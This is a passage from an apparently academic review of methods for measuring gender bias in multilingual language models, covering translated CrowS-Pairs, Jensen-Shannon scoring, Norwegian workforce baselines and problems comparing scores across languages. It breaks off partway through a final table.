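The most direct substitute for a gendered pronoun is a noun for a man or a woman. Filipino uses "siya" for both "he" and "she", and "asawa" for both "husband" and "wife". When Gamboa and Lee (2024) translated CrowS-Pairs for *Filipino Benchmarks for Measuring Sexist and Homophobic Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, "It was his wife's duty to wash the dishes" and its "her husband" version became the same sentence. They therefore added "babae" (woman) or "lalaki" (man), as Filipino speakers do when gender matters, so that "asawang babae" means "wife" and "asawang lalaki" means "husband". Where the English had pronouns, they replaced the first with "the woman" or "the man" and translated the rest as "siya".

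These nouns convey little about a person beyond gender and adulthood, but they emphasize gender. A Filipino sentence that specifies a female spouse draws more attention to gender than an English sentence with "wife", which may affect a model's results. On the 131 gender pairs, mBERT preferred the more stereotypical sentence 57.3% of the time and XLM-R base 47.3%. The margin of error is about 8.6 percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from 50%.

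Words for relatives can mark age, and some don't mark gender. Indonesian "kakak" and "adik" mean an older and a younger sibling of either gender, so they can't be used to mark gender. Japanese has separate words for older and younger brothers. *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages* (Kaneko, Imankulova and colleagues, 2022) uses "ani" and "ane" for "brother" and "sister", so it compares older siblings. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach and Dataset for Probing Gender Stereotypes*, Steinborn, Dufter and colleagues (2022) considered allowing only words such as "mother", "wife" and "sister", but decided against it because this would exclude too many sentences about work and sport.

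Names can be used in templates on almost any topic. Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023), in *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, used them to probe models in six Indian languages because names usually indicate gender even where pronouns and nouns do not. They translated the 14 English templates of DisCo, which compares a model's completions for male and female names, and had native speakers correct the translations. Their score, from 0 to 1, is the share of completions that the model associates with one gender. XLM-R base scored 0.83 in Hindi and 0.94 in Bengali. Hindi verbs can change with the person's gender, which could influence the completions. Bengali verbs do not, so verb agreement cannot explain the Bengali score, though other differences between the male and female names could.

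In India, a name can indicate religion, caste and region as well as gender. In *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with 300 American names and then with 300 Indian ones. With the American names, MuRIL, a model trained on more Indian text, looked less biased than mBERT. With the Indian names, MuRIL showed more stereotypical associations, probably because it had learned more about those names. A low bias score can therefore mean that a model has learned too little about the names to connect them with a gender.

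Kaneko and colleagues found a smaller effect when they replaced transliterated English names with local ones, for example "Shelly" with "Misaki", in Japanese and Russian translations of 262 CrowS-Pairs items. No model's score changed by more than 2.3 points, or six pairs. However, the score also covers pairs without names, which dilutes any effect.

### Sentence pairs in five languages

Steinborn and colleagues used names to build a test that works in English, Finnish, German, Indonesian and Thai. They rejected fixed templates because gender agreement breaks many English frames in languages such as German. They started instead from the gender sentences in CrowS-Pairs, each of which has its own wording, and edited them in three steps:

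1. They removed pairs that did not isolate a gender stereotype, such as pairs that contrasted two racial groups. They also removed pairs about clothing, because clothes mean different things in different cultures.
2. Where only a pronoun showed the person's gender, they replaced it with a name. "He is a pilot" and "She is a pilot" became "Robert is a pilot" and "Olivia is a pilot". They used just four names in English to keep the translation simple.
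3. They chose common male and female names in each target language, and paid native speakers to translate the sentences using only those names.

Each language has 212 sentence pairs. The masking follows CrowS-Pairs, so the names stay visible and can consist of several tokens. The stereotypes still come from American crowdworkers. Steinborn and colleagues assume that most of these stereotypes, such as the link between women and childcare, are worth testing everywhere.

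### The Jensen-Shannon measure

CrowS-Pairs counts how often a model prefers the stereotypical sentence in a pair but ignores how strong each preference is, which makes bias harder to detect in a small test. Steinborn and colleagues give the example of a model that prefers the stereotype 55% of the time. With 200 pairs, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so the expected result is less than one and a half standard errors from 50%.

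To keep more of the information in the model's output, they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution is. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. For each masked token, $P$ is the model's full distribution over its vocabulary. The other distribution, $G$, gives the correct token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. The score for the token compares the distances in the two sentences:

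$$S_{\text{JSD}} = \sqrt{\text{JSD}(P^{\text{more}} \,\|\, G)} - \sqrt{\text{JSD}(P^{\text{less}} \,\|\, G)}$$

$P^{\text{more}}$ comes from the more stereotypical sentence and $P^{\text{less}}$ from the other. A negative score means the model predicts the token better in the more stereotypical sentence. Steinborn and colleagues average the scores over the shared tokens in each pair and then over all pairs.

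Although the definition compares whole distributions, the terms for all the incorrect tokens cancel out. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, the divergence is

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, G) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p\log_2 p - (p+1)\log_2(p+1) + 2\,\right]$$

The measure therefore uses the same probabilities as CrowS-Pairs. It keeps the size of the difference and puts it on a different scale. Suppose that a model predicts "pilot" with these invented probabilities:

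| | "Robert is a pilot." | "Olivia is a pilot." |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "pilot" | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Divergence from the correct answer | 0.311 | 0.549 |
| Square root | 0.558 | 0.741 |

The score for "pilot" is 0.558 − 0.741 = −0.183. If the model predicts "is", "a" and the full stop equally well in both sentences, the average over the four shared tokens is −0.046.

The Jensen-Shannon measure gives little weight to words that the model assigns a low probability. If the probabilities of "pilot" were 0.002 and 0.001, the ratio would still be two to one, but the token's score would be only −0.002. On the logarithmic scale of CrowS-Pairs, any two-to-one ratio gives the same difference. The Jensen-Shannon measure thus limits the influence of extreme values, but it can also make a model look nearly neutral in a language where it rarely predicts the informative words.

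### Results for mBERT and XLM-R

Steinborn and colleagues tested mBERT and XLM-R base. The table gives their scores with standard errors. The Jensen-Shannon scores are in thousandths, and the counts are the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence won under the CrowS-Pairs measure:

| Language | mBERT, Jensen-Shannon | XLM-R, Jensen-Shannon | mBERT, count | XLM-R, count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
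| English | −0.05 ± 1 | −1 ± 2 | 57 ± 3 | 62 ± 3 |
| German | −1 ± 2 | −2 ± 2 | 57 ± 3 | 51 ± 3 |
| Indonesian | −3 ± 1 | −4 ± 2 | 46 ± 3 | 51 ± 3 |
| Thai | −4 ± 2 | −4 ± 2 | 60 ± 3 | 57 ± 3 |
| Finnish | −0.2 ± 2 | −3 ± 2 | 44 ± 3 | 51 ± 3 |

All ten Jensen-Shannon scores are negative, and Steinborn and colleagues conclude that both models show gender bias in all five languages. The evidence for individual languages is weaker than their conclusion implies. Only the Indonesian and Thai scores are at least two standard errors from zero. In Finnish, neither model shows a clear stereotypical bias on either measure, and mBERT's count leans in the anti-stereotypical direction. The ten scores are also not independent, because the sentences are translations of each other.

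The two measures give different results for English, where XLM-R has its highest count, 62%, but a Jensen-Shannon score close to zero. Steinborn and colleagues consider their measure better partly because its results are always in the direction of the stereotype, whereas the counts sometimes fall below 50%. This assumes that the models have learned the stereotypes, which is what the test is supposed to find out. They are more cautious when discussing limitations, acknowledging that the opposite of a stereotype is often within the margin of error. On the much larger original CrowS-Pairs, which covers many kinds of bias, the score was −4 ± 1 for both models, so the small number of pairs is part of the problem.

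Splitting words into pieces adds noise, because the visible pieces of a word make the masked piece easy to guess. In the German translation of "Women are terrible at handiwork", five of mBERT's eight shared tokens are pieces of longer words. For that translation, the count favours the sentence about men, while the Jensen-Shannon score favours the sentence about women. Finnish probably has the same problem, because its words are long.

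### Naming the speaker in EuroGEST

*EuroGEST* extends GEST, the set of first-person sentences about stereotypes, to 30 European languages and tests 24 generative models. If a sentence such as "I am emotional" is the same for men and women in a language, *EuroGEST* adds a gendered speaker outside the sentence, as in "'I am emotional,' she said" or "'I am emotional,' the woman said".

Seven languages can use only the version of the frame with a noun. Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish have no gendered pronoun, while Greek, Spanish and Galician normally omit the pronoun in this frame, so "he said" and "she said" are both "dijo" in Spanish. The Finnish frames end in "mies sanoi" (the man said) and "nainen sanoi" (the woman said). The method covers many topics without changing the original sentences, and 3,257 of the 3,565 passed the quality checks in Finnish. The Turkish frame is less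 natural because the researchers kept the noun at the end to match the other languages, although a translator advised placing it before the quotation. They warn that the Turkish results may be less reliable.

To score a pair, the researchers compute the average log probability per token, $\bar{\ell}$, for each full sentence and convert the difference into a number between 0 and 1:

$$r_{\text{masc}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar{\ell}(S_{\text{masc}}) - \bar{\ell}(S_{\text{fem}}))}}$$

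A value above 0.5 means the model favours the masculine version. The formula in *EuroGEST* reverses the two sentences, which contradicts the paper's description of the score. The stereotype rate is the average for stereotypes about men divided by the average for stereotypes about women.

A general preference for masculine forms cancels out of this rate in GEST, but not here, because $r_{\text{masc}}$ cannot exceed 1. For example, averages of 0.60 and 0.40 give a rate of 1.5. If the model's odds of choosing the masculine version then quadrupled for every sentence, the averages would rise to 0.86 and 0.73 and the rate would fall to 1.18. A model with a strong masculine default can therefore look less stereotyped than it is.

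Nearly all the models associated women with being beautiful, empathetic and neat, and men with being leaders, strong, tough and professional. The stereotype rate rose with model size and was generally higher in languages that a model officially supports. These results come from generative models, so they are not direct evidence about mBERT or XLM-R.

The sentences and frames can be used on masked models with a different score. In Finnish, a researcher can mask the noun before "sanoi" and compare "mies" with "nainen", if each is a single token. The log probability bias score then removes the model's general preference for one noun. In Turkish, the researcher could use the more natural word order, because a masked model uses the quotation as context even when it follows the gap. The left-to-right sentence score cannot be used on masked models, but a pseudo-log-likelihood could replace it.

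### Asking for a name in Persian

Persian also has no gendered pronouns, so Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, asked four generative models to supply names instead. A typical prompt describes a friend who is a teacher and asks for the friend's name. The 96 prompts covered academic fields, professions, colours and sports. The researchers ran each one about 100 times per model, in Persian and in English, and used two online tools to classify the names by gender. The tools disagreed on 13.2% of the Persian names and 3.5% of the English ones, so the researchers also consulted Iran's official name register.

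The models gave engineers, plumbers and carpenters almost only male names in both languages, and mostly gave nurses female ones. Kalhor and Bahrak conclude that gender disparities are larger in Persian than in English in all four areas. Persian prompts did generally produce fewer female names. But the researchers also calculated an index of how far the names are from an even split:

$$\text{index} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |2p_i - 1|$$

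Here $p_i$ is the share of female names for item $i$, such as one sport, and $N$ is the number of items. This index was higher in English for every model except Gemini 2.0 Flash, a result that conflicts with the paper's overall conclusion.

The two results can both be correct because they measure different things. If every sport had 20% female names, the index would be 0.6. If half the sports had only male names and the other half only female names, the index would be 1, although half of all names would be female. The study therefore supports the claim that the models favor male names more in Persian, but not that they separate the genders more sharply there.

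Repeated sampling can also exaggerate a small preference. A model that slightly prefers one male name may give it in nearly all 100 runs, which pushes the index towards 1. A masked model avoids this because it returns a probability for every name in its vocabulary. A researcher could mask the name in a Persian sentence about a nurse, add up the probabilities separately for matched lists of female and male names, and compare the totals with those for the same sentence with the job also masked. The researcher could reuse the occupations and other topics, but only single-token names would fit the mask.

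### Languages that omit the subject

Japanese has words for "he" ("kare") and "she" ("kanojo"), but speakers usually leave the subject out when the context makes it clear. Someone who has just mentioned a friend can say "kangoshi desu", literally "is a nurse". "Kanojo wa kangoshi desu" ("she is a nurse") is also correct, but the pronoun draws attention to the person, often as a contrast with someone else. "Kanojo" can also mean "girlfriend". A template with an explicit pronoun is therefore much less usual in Japanese than in English. The model's training data contains fewer sentences like it, and those may come disproportionately from fiction and translations. Such templates produced much higher bias scores than translated natural sentences in most of the Japanese models that Kaneko and colleagues tested.

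Translation often removes the pronoun. Kaneko and colleagues checked translations of news sentences containing "he" or "she" and found that only about 60% of the Japanese translations kept a word that showed the gender, compared with over 80% in German, Portuguese and Russian. In one example, "He owns a grocery store" became a sentence with no subject.

Their own method can run on such sentences. It uses gendered words in the English text to sort the translations into male and female groups, scores each translation with AULA, and counts how often a male sentence scores higher than a female one, giving more weight to pairs with similar content. They argue that the surrounding words still carry information about gender. But if neither translation contains a gendered word, the score compares only the topics. It may show that sentences about baseball are more predictable to the model than sentences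 about nursing, but not that the model associates baseball with men. The same concern applies to Indonesian, which has a single pronoun for "he" and "she". The Indonesian model scored 52.4% on translated talks, a small but significant preference for the male group.

A better template omits the subject where Japanese speakers would, and names a person where the sentence needs one. In *Politeness Stereotypes and Attack Vectors*, Steinborn, Maronikolakis and Schütze (2023) used the frame "[MASK] said '(I) will [verb]'" for Japanese and Korean. The mask stands for the speaker, and the quotation omits "I", as is normal in both languages. They tested ten popular masked models per language, using 142 Japanese and 107 Korean verbs. "He" was more likely than "she" in all ten Korean models and seven of the Japanese ones.

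They also varied the verb endings, which show how polite the speaker is. "She" was most strongly associated with polite but informal speech, and "he" with rude and formal speech. A Japanese template needs a verb ending, so the polite "desu" in a sentence about a nurse may shift the score for reasons unrelated to the job. Testing every occupation at several politeness levels would show how large this effect is.

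The three researchers chose only models that have a single token each for "he" and "she". mBERT does not meet this condition in Japanese because it treats each character as a separate token. "He" is 彼 (kare) and "she" is 彼女 (kanojo), so "she" takes two tokens, the first of which is also the token for "he". The probability of 彼 in a single gap could therefore reflect either "he" or the start of "she", and a probe for mBERT would need to score the whole word or use names instead.

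## Testing mBERT and XLM-R against workforce statistics

If a model assigns Norwegian nurses a female share of 90%, it is strongly biased relative to the normative baseline of equal treatment of genders, but it may be about right relative to the descriptive baseline of real workforce shares.

Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, scored the same models against both baselines. Their score is half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

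$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{g} p(g) \ln \frac{p(g)}{q(g)}$$

Here $p(g)$ is the desired share of gender $g$ in a job and $q(g)$ is the share the model gives it. In the United States, 92% of dental assistants are women. A model that gives this job a female share of 50% scores 0 against equality and 0.21 against the workforce. A model that gives it a female share of 92% scores 0.31 against equality and 0 against the workforce. No model can score 0 on both unless men and women hold the job in equal numbers.

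Shrestha and Srinivasan tested English models on a fifth of a list of 225 US professions, using templates mostly adapted from BEC-Pro. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Distance from equality | Distance from the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.032 | 0.107 |
| BERT base | 0.096 | 0.136 |
| BERT large | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0004 | 0.123 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0008 | 0.118 |

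BERT base was closer to the workforce statistics (0.040) than to equality (0.164) for jobs done mostly by women, but closer to equality (0.046) than to the workforce statistics (0.270) for jobs done mostly by men. Which jobs BERT appears to get wrong therefore depends on the baseline.

The two Llama models, which are generative, look almost perfectly fair by the normative baseline. This may be partly due to the scoring method, which derives each gender's share from the model's loss on the whole sentence. If that loss is an average over tokens, swapping one gendered word changes it very little, so both genders' shares come out close to 50% for every job.

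### Norwegian jobs, pronouns and names

Touileb and colleagues used the descriptive baseline to test mBERT, XLM-R and four Norwegian models. They took 418 occupations and their gender shares from Norway's statistics bureau. The occupations range from midwives, 99.8% of whom are women, to coastal skippers, all of whom are men. Women hold at least 75% of the positions in 31 occupations, and men do in 106. Another 49 are balanced, with women holding between 45% and 55% of the positions.

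The evaluation has five tasks. Two mask the pronoun and compare the probabilities of "hun" (she) and "han" (he). The other three give a first name, mask the occupation, and compare the occupation's probability after female and male names. The 90 female and 71 male names were among the most common in Norway between 1880 and 2021.

For each job, they calculated the female share, without correcting for the prior. A share above 50% makes it a female job according to the model, and a share below 50% a male one. They classified the official figures in the same way and compared the two with a measure called F1. For female jobs, precision is the proportion of the jobs the model labels female that really are, and recall is the proportion of the real female jobs that it finds. F1 combines the two:

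$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 for female jobs and the F1 for male jobs, so both count equally even if one group is larger. A perfect model scores 1. NB-BERT in this table is a Norwegian model:

| Frame | Masked word | mBERT | XLM-R | NB-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [pronoun] is a [occupation] | Pronoun | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
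| [pronoun] works as a [occupation] | Pronoun | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| [name] is a [occupation] | Occupation | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| [name] works as a [occupation] | Occupation | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| the [occupation] [name], balanced jobs | Occupation | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| the [occupation] [name], clearly gendered jobs | Occupation | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

In both pronoun tasks, all four Norwegian models scored higher than the two multilingual ones. The comparison between mBERT and NB-BERT is close to an experiment, because NB-BERT's developers started from mBERT and continued training it on Norwegian text (Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2023, *NorBench*). With the frame "is a", this extra training raised the score from 0.52 to 0.75. mBERT's low score is therefore probably due more to too little Norwegian training text than to any limit in the model's design.

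The F1 for each gender shows what kind of errors the multilingual models make:

| Frame | mBERT, female jobs | mBERT, male jobs | XLM-R, female jobs | XLM-R, male jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [pronoun] is a | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| [pronoun] works as a | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| [name] is a | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| [name] works as a | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

mBERT's 0.74 for male jobs looks respectable, but a model can get a score like this without distinguishing between jobs at all. Take a list of 60 male and 40 female jobs, and a model that prefers "han" every time. Its precision for male jobs is 0.60 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.75. For female jobs its F1 is 0, and its macro F1 is about 0.38. With "works as a", mBERT scored 0.76 and 0.07, very close to this pattern. It even leaned male for nurses in the frame "is a".

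XLM-R was better at distinguishing male jobs from female ones with "is a", but with "works as a" it labelled many more jobs female, and its F1 for male jobs fell by about half with both pronouns and names. The two multilingual models have similar macro scores for "works as a", 0.42 and 0.50, but err in opposite directions.

Macro F1 is least informative for balanced jobs, because it ignores how far a share is from 50%. Women make up 51.6% of Norwegian doctors and 48.1% of lawyers. If a model gives doctors a female share of 49%, that counts as wrong, while a share of 99% counts as right. Touileb and colleagues therefore also compared the shares directly for a few hand-picked jobs. All six models were far from the real figures for balanced jobs and mostly treated those jobs as male.

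### Scoring both baselines by counting jobs

In *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, the same three researchers then developed a pair of scores for the two baselines. They replaced the two pronouns with 28 person words, such as "the woman", "the brothers" and "he", and combined them with six verb phrases covering the past, present and future, because Touileb had earlier found that tense affects the results. With 415 Norwegian occupations, this makes 69,720 probes. They also built probe sets for France, the United Kingdom and the United States, each with that country's statistics.

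For each job, they average the probabilities of the female words and of the male words and turn them into a female share. They then sort the job into one of three classes: female-dominated if the share is above 55%, male-dominated if it is below 45%, and balanced in between. With $c_j$ for the class of job $j$ according to the model, $r_j$ for its class in the official statistics, and $N$ jobs, the scores amount to:

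$$\text{normative} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[c_j = \text{balanced}], \qquad \text{descriptive} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[c_j = r_j]$$

The normative score is the percentage of jobs for which the model is close to even. The descriptive score is the percentage of jobs that it puts in the right class. Although the paper calls these bias scores, higher is better for both.

All ten monolingual models scored higher on the descriptive baseline. In the UK set, RoBERTa large got 0% on the normative baseline and 34.56% on the descriptive one, which reads as a model that is unfair but somewhat realistic. However, its correct answers all come from one class:

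| Model and country | Descriptive score | From balanced jobs | From female-dominated jobs | From male-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa large, UK | 34.56 | 0.00 | 34.56 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa large, US | 42.81 | 0.00 | 42.81 | 0.00 |
| BERT base, UK | 35.33 | 1.54 | 33.02 | 0.77 |
| BERT base, US | 43.29 | 2.39 | 39.93 | 0.95 |
| CamemBERT, France | 34.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 34.10 |

A program that ignored the sentence and returned "female" for every job would get the same result as RoBERTa. Its score would be the percentage of female-dominated jobs on the list, because it would be right only for those. RoBERTa base has the same descriptive scores as RoBERTa large in both countries, which also suggests a constant answer. The difference between 34.56% and 42.81% therefore reflects only the larger proportion of female-dominated jobs on the US list and doesn't measure how well RoBERTa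 reflects either country. BERT base beats the constant answer by less than one percentage point in both countries.

RoBERTa's constant "female" answer is surprising, because other probes found that it leaned male. *UnMASKed* gave it 700 English prompts about work and compared the total probability of "he", "him" and "his" with that of "she", "her" and "hers". RoBERTa favoured the male pronouns in six of seven areas of work, all except fashion. The constant answer may therefore come from the choice of person words or from averaging their raw probabilities.

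Grammatical agreement is another possible cause of the French result. CamemBERT and the other French model, BARThez, were right only about male-dominated jobs. The French probes pair each person word with the matching form of the job title, so agreement can affect the scores as it can in German BEC-Pro.

### mBERT and XLM-R on the same scores

Samuel and colleagues applied the two scores to mBERT, XLM-R and many Norwegian models. NorT5 small, one of their own models, is useful here because it almost always leans female:

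| Model | Normative score | Descriptive score | From balanced jobs | From female-dominated jobs | From male-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 24.7 | 41.9 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 32.0 |
| XLM-R base | 16.6 | 37.0 | 1.7 | 23.3 | 12.0 |
| XLM-R large | 19.2 | 46.6 | 2.1 | 18.1 | 26.5 |
| NB-BERT base | 18.6 | 36.5 | 1.5 | 23.7 | 11.4 |
| NorT5 small | 0.1 | 34.1 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 0.0 |

mBERT is more realistic than XLM-R base and NB-BERT base by the descriptive total, although those two models had a higher macro F1 in the two pronoun tasks. This is because mBERT gets most of its correct answers from male-dominated jobs, and the Norwegian list contains more of those.

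The size of each class can be estimated from published figures. NorT5 small's score implies that about 34% of the jobs are female-dominated. Balanced jobs made up 49 of the 418 in the earlier study, or 12%, which leaves about 54% male-dominated. Dividing each model's correct answers by the size of the class gives the percentage of that class it got right:

| Model | Female-dominated jobs | Male-dominated jobs | Balanced jobs | Average of the three |
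|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 19% | 59% | 29% | 36% |
| XLM-R base | 68% | 22% | 15% | 35% |
| XLM-R large | 53% | 49% | 18% | 40% |
| Always "male" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 33% |

Answering "male" for every job would give a descriptive score of about 54%. This is higher than the score of any model in *NorBench*, where the best, a model trained only on Norwegian Wikipedia, scored 50.4%. When the three classes count equally, mBERT and XLM-R base do barely better than giving the same answer for every job. XLM-R large does somewhat better and is the only one of the three models that does about equally well on male- and female-dominated jobs.

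mBERT also has the highest normative score of all the models. Samuel and colleagues suggest that its male lean skews the metric, since a one-sided model can get a high total while failing to represent the other gender. This is a fair warning about the descriptive score, but it doesn't explain the normative one, because a model that always leaned male would score zero. mBERT's score is high because its female share falls between 45% and 55% for a quarter of the jobs. Only about 14% of those jobs are really balanced, little more than the 12% expected from picking jobs at random. The even shares may simply mean that mBERT has learned little about many Norwegian job titles.

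XLM-R base leans female on the new probes, whereas it leaned male with the pronoun frame "is a". NB-BERT large, one of the best models on macro F1, also got almost every female-dominated job right on these probes but only about one in eight male-dominated ones. The jobs are nearly the same in both tests, so the person words, the verb phrases or the averaging must have reversed the lean.

### Separating a general lean from differences between jobs

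A total can hide a constant answer because it mixes two properties. *Stereotype and Skew* (2021) measures them separately in a task that requires a model to resolve gendered pronouns. Skew is the difference between a model's performance on male and on female pronouns. Stereotype is the difference between its performance on sentences that match a stereotype and on sentences that contradict it. BERT had these F1 scores, in percent:

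| | Matches the stereotype | Contradicts the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Male pronouns | 69.3 | 58.0 |
| Female pronouns | 31.4 | 8.2 |

BERT's skew is 43.8, the average of the two differences between the rows. Its stereotype score is 17.3, the average of the two differences between the columns. Among the six models, RoBERTa had the least skew and the most stereotype, while DistilBERT had the most skew and the least stereotype. *Stereotype and Skew* suggests a trade-off between the two. Part of this trade-off may result from how the scores are calculated, since a model that always chose the same gender could not treat jobs differently.

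The same problem can make a multilingual model look less biased than a monolingual one. In *UnMASKed*, the effect size is 0.5 when male and female pronouns are equally favoured, with higher values leaning male. mBERT leaned male in all seven areas of work:

| Area | BERT base | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Art and design | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
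| Health | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Finance | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Service management | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Fashion | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Sports | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

*UnMASKed* concludes that multilingual models tend to be less biased because their values are more often close to 0.5. mBERT's largest improvement over BERT, by far, was in fashion. BERT leaned strongly female there, as the stereotype predicts, and mBERT leaned slightly male, as it did everywhere else. mBERT's general preference for male pronouns therefore counts as a reduction in bias.

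Comparisons of models on a descriptive score should at least report the results for each class next to the score of the best constant answer. It also helps to report the correlation between a model's female shares and the workforce shares, because a constant answer has no such correlation. Friðriksdóttir and Einarsson used one for Icelandic, and the model with the strongest male lean scored best on it.

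### How good the workforce figures are

The descriptive baseline is only as accurate as the statistics behind it. For the World Bank study *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who usually does various jobs in their country. Across 12 occupations, the American answers correlated at 0.95 with official statistics. The Indian correlation was only 0.42, which was not statistically significant with so few jobs, but it rose to 0.89 for the five formal jobs, such as doctor and engineer. The mismatch was concentrated in informal work, where official surveys tend to undercount women.

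In India, then, a model could be marked wrong for associating women with a job that many of them do. Kazemi and colleagues found no comparable official figures for Kenya or Nigeria, so a descriptive test in Swahili would need another source. A survey like theirs could provide one, although they recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements and measured only perceptions.

People's beliefs about who does a job can also differ from workforce statistics. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the job choices of generative models matched these beliefs more closely than they matched US labour statistics. If masked models behave the same way, a poor match with workforce statistics may mean that a model has accurately learned a common belief.

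### Traits in Norwegian models

No workforce figures exist for traits such as "friendly" or "creative", and equality is the usual baseline. *Ableism, Ageism, Gender, and Nationality bias in Norwegian and Multilingual Language Models* (Sjåvik and Touileb, 2025) tested such traits on six models. The two multilingual models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, are generative, so the results do not cover mBERT or XLM-R. Two of the four Norwegian models, NB-BERT large and NorBERT3 large, are masked.

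Each model filled a gap in a sentence by choosing a positive, negative or neutral option. The sentence either described a person and left out the trait, or gave the trait and left out the person. Sjåvik and Touileb then used Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 to 1, to measure the rank correlation between female gender and positive answers.

Without an example in the prompt, only two of the twelve correlations were significant, and both were tiny, at 0.06 for GPT-4 and 0.04 for NorMistral, a Norwegian generative model. With one example, which only the generative models received, five of eight were significant, but none was above 0.07. All seven significant correlations were positive, so these models chose positive options slightly more often for women.

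Gender made more difference in combination with age, disability and nationality. In sentences about men, NB-BERT chose a positive trait 18.0 percentage points more often for people who were young, not disabled or from a rich country than for people who were older, disabled or from a poor one. For women, the gap was 8.6 points. NorBERT3's gaps were similar, at 17.0 points for men and 5.7 for women. When NB-BERT chose the person instead of the trait, the gap was larger for women, at 14.9 points, than for men, at −1.7.

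Sjåvik and Touileb conclude that most of the models handle gender better than the other categories, but the evidence for the two masked models is limited. NorBERT3 had a correlation of about 0.06 in one version, nearly the same as GPT-4's, but GPT-4's was highly significant and NorBERT3's was not. This implies that the masked models were tested on far fewer sentences, so the test could easily have missed a weak link between gender and positive traits in them.

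## Comparing scores between languages and between models

On the DisCo probe, where 1 means fully biased, Vashishtha and colleagues measured 0.78 for XLM-R base in English and 0.94 in Bengali. The two scores come from different sentences, names and tokens. Any of these can change the score even if the model has learned the same associations in both languages, so the higher score in Bengali does not necessarily mean that the model is more biased in that language.

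### What two scores must have in common

Suppose a model has learned a gender association of strength $B$, and a probe in language $L$ turns it into a score $S_L$. A simple way to describe the relationship is:

$$S_L = a_L + b_L B + e$$

The offset $a_L$ is the score of a model with no gender associations, the slope $b_L$ is how strongly the score responds to an association, and $e$ is noise from the particular sentences. A higher score means a stronger association only if both languages have the same offset and slope and the noise is small. In an invented example, the association strength $B$ is 1 in both English and Swahili. English has an offset of 0 and a slope of 0.8, so the model scores 0.8 in English. Swahili has an offset of 0.2 and a slope of 0.3, so the model scores 0.5 and looks less biased in Swahili.

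Translating the frame can change both values. Spanish uses "ser" for lasting qualities and "estar" for temporary states, where English uses "is" for both. *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models* (Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) points out that "Obama está bueno" suggests Obama is good-looking, not that he is a good person. A Spanish frame with "está" therefore favours different adjectives from the English frame with "is". *From Measurement to Mitigation* translated "He never liked [MASK]" into Maltese, and the model filled the gap with the ending "-ha", which turned the verb into "liked her". The researchers had to add the article "il-" (the) to get nouns.

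Gendered job titles also make scores differ between languages. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) measures how accurately BERT's vectors reveal a person's gender. For women in jobs that contradict the stereotype, accuracy was 46% overall but 83% when the job title had a female ending. A language that always marks gender in job titles would therefore give a very different result from one that never does.

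Word frequency and tokenization also vary between languages. BERT's tokenizer splits "Narendra Modi" into five pieces, while many common English names need only one token per word. If female names in one language are rarer or longer than male ones, the probe can show a gender gap there that it would not show in other languages.

The lists of jobs and names also affect the scores. RoBERTa's descriptive score was higher for the United States than for the United Kingdom only because the American list contained a larger share of female-dominated jobs. Vashishtha's probe has 164 pairs of names in Hindi but only 19 in Tamil, so the Tamil score depends much more on a few names.

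Some stereotypes in a translated test do not exist in the target culture. Gamboa and colleagues report that the French version of CrowS-Pairs dropped items linking gay people with the colour pink and with cooking, because French readers would not recognise them. A model may therefore score low on a translated test only because the stereotypes in it are unfamiliar in that culture. Even speakers of one language can disagree about what counts as bias. Hada, Diddee and colleagues (2024), in *Akal Badi ya Bias*, found that Hindi-speaking women in rural and low-income communities held varied views of it.

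### Weak prediction can push a score either way

The remaining problem is that models predict words less reliably in languages with little training text. How this affects a model's apparent fairness depends on the measure, although people often assume that it makes the model look fair.

Take a set of sentence pairs and let the stereotypical sentence score higher than the other by 0.25 on average. The difference varies from pair to pair, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The two columns below show the same average preference with different amounts of noise:

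| Measure | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
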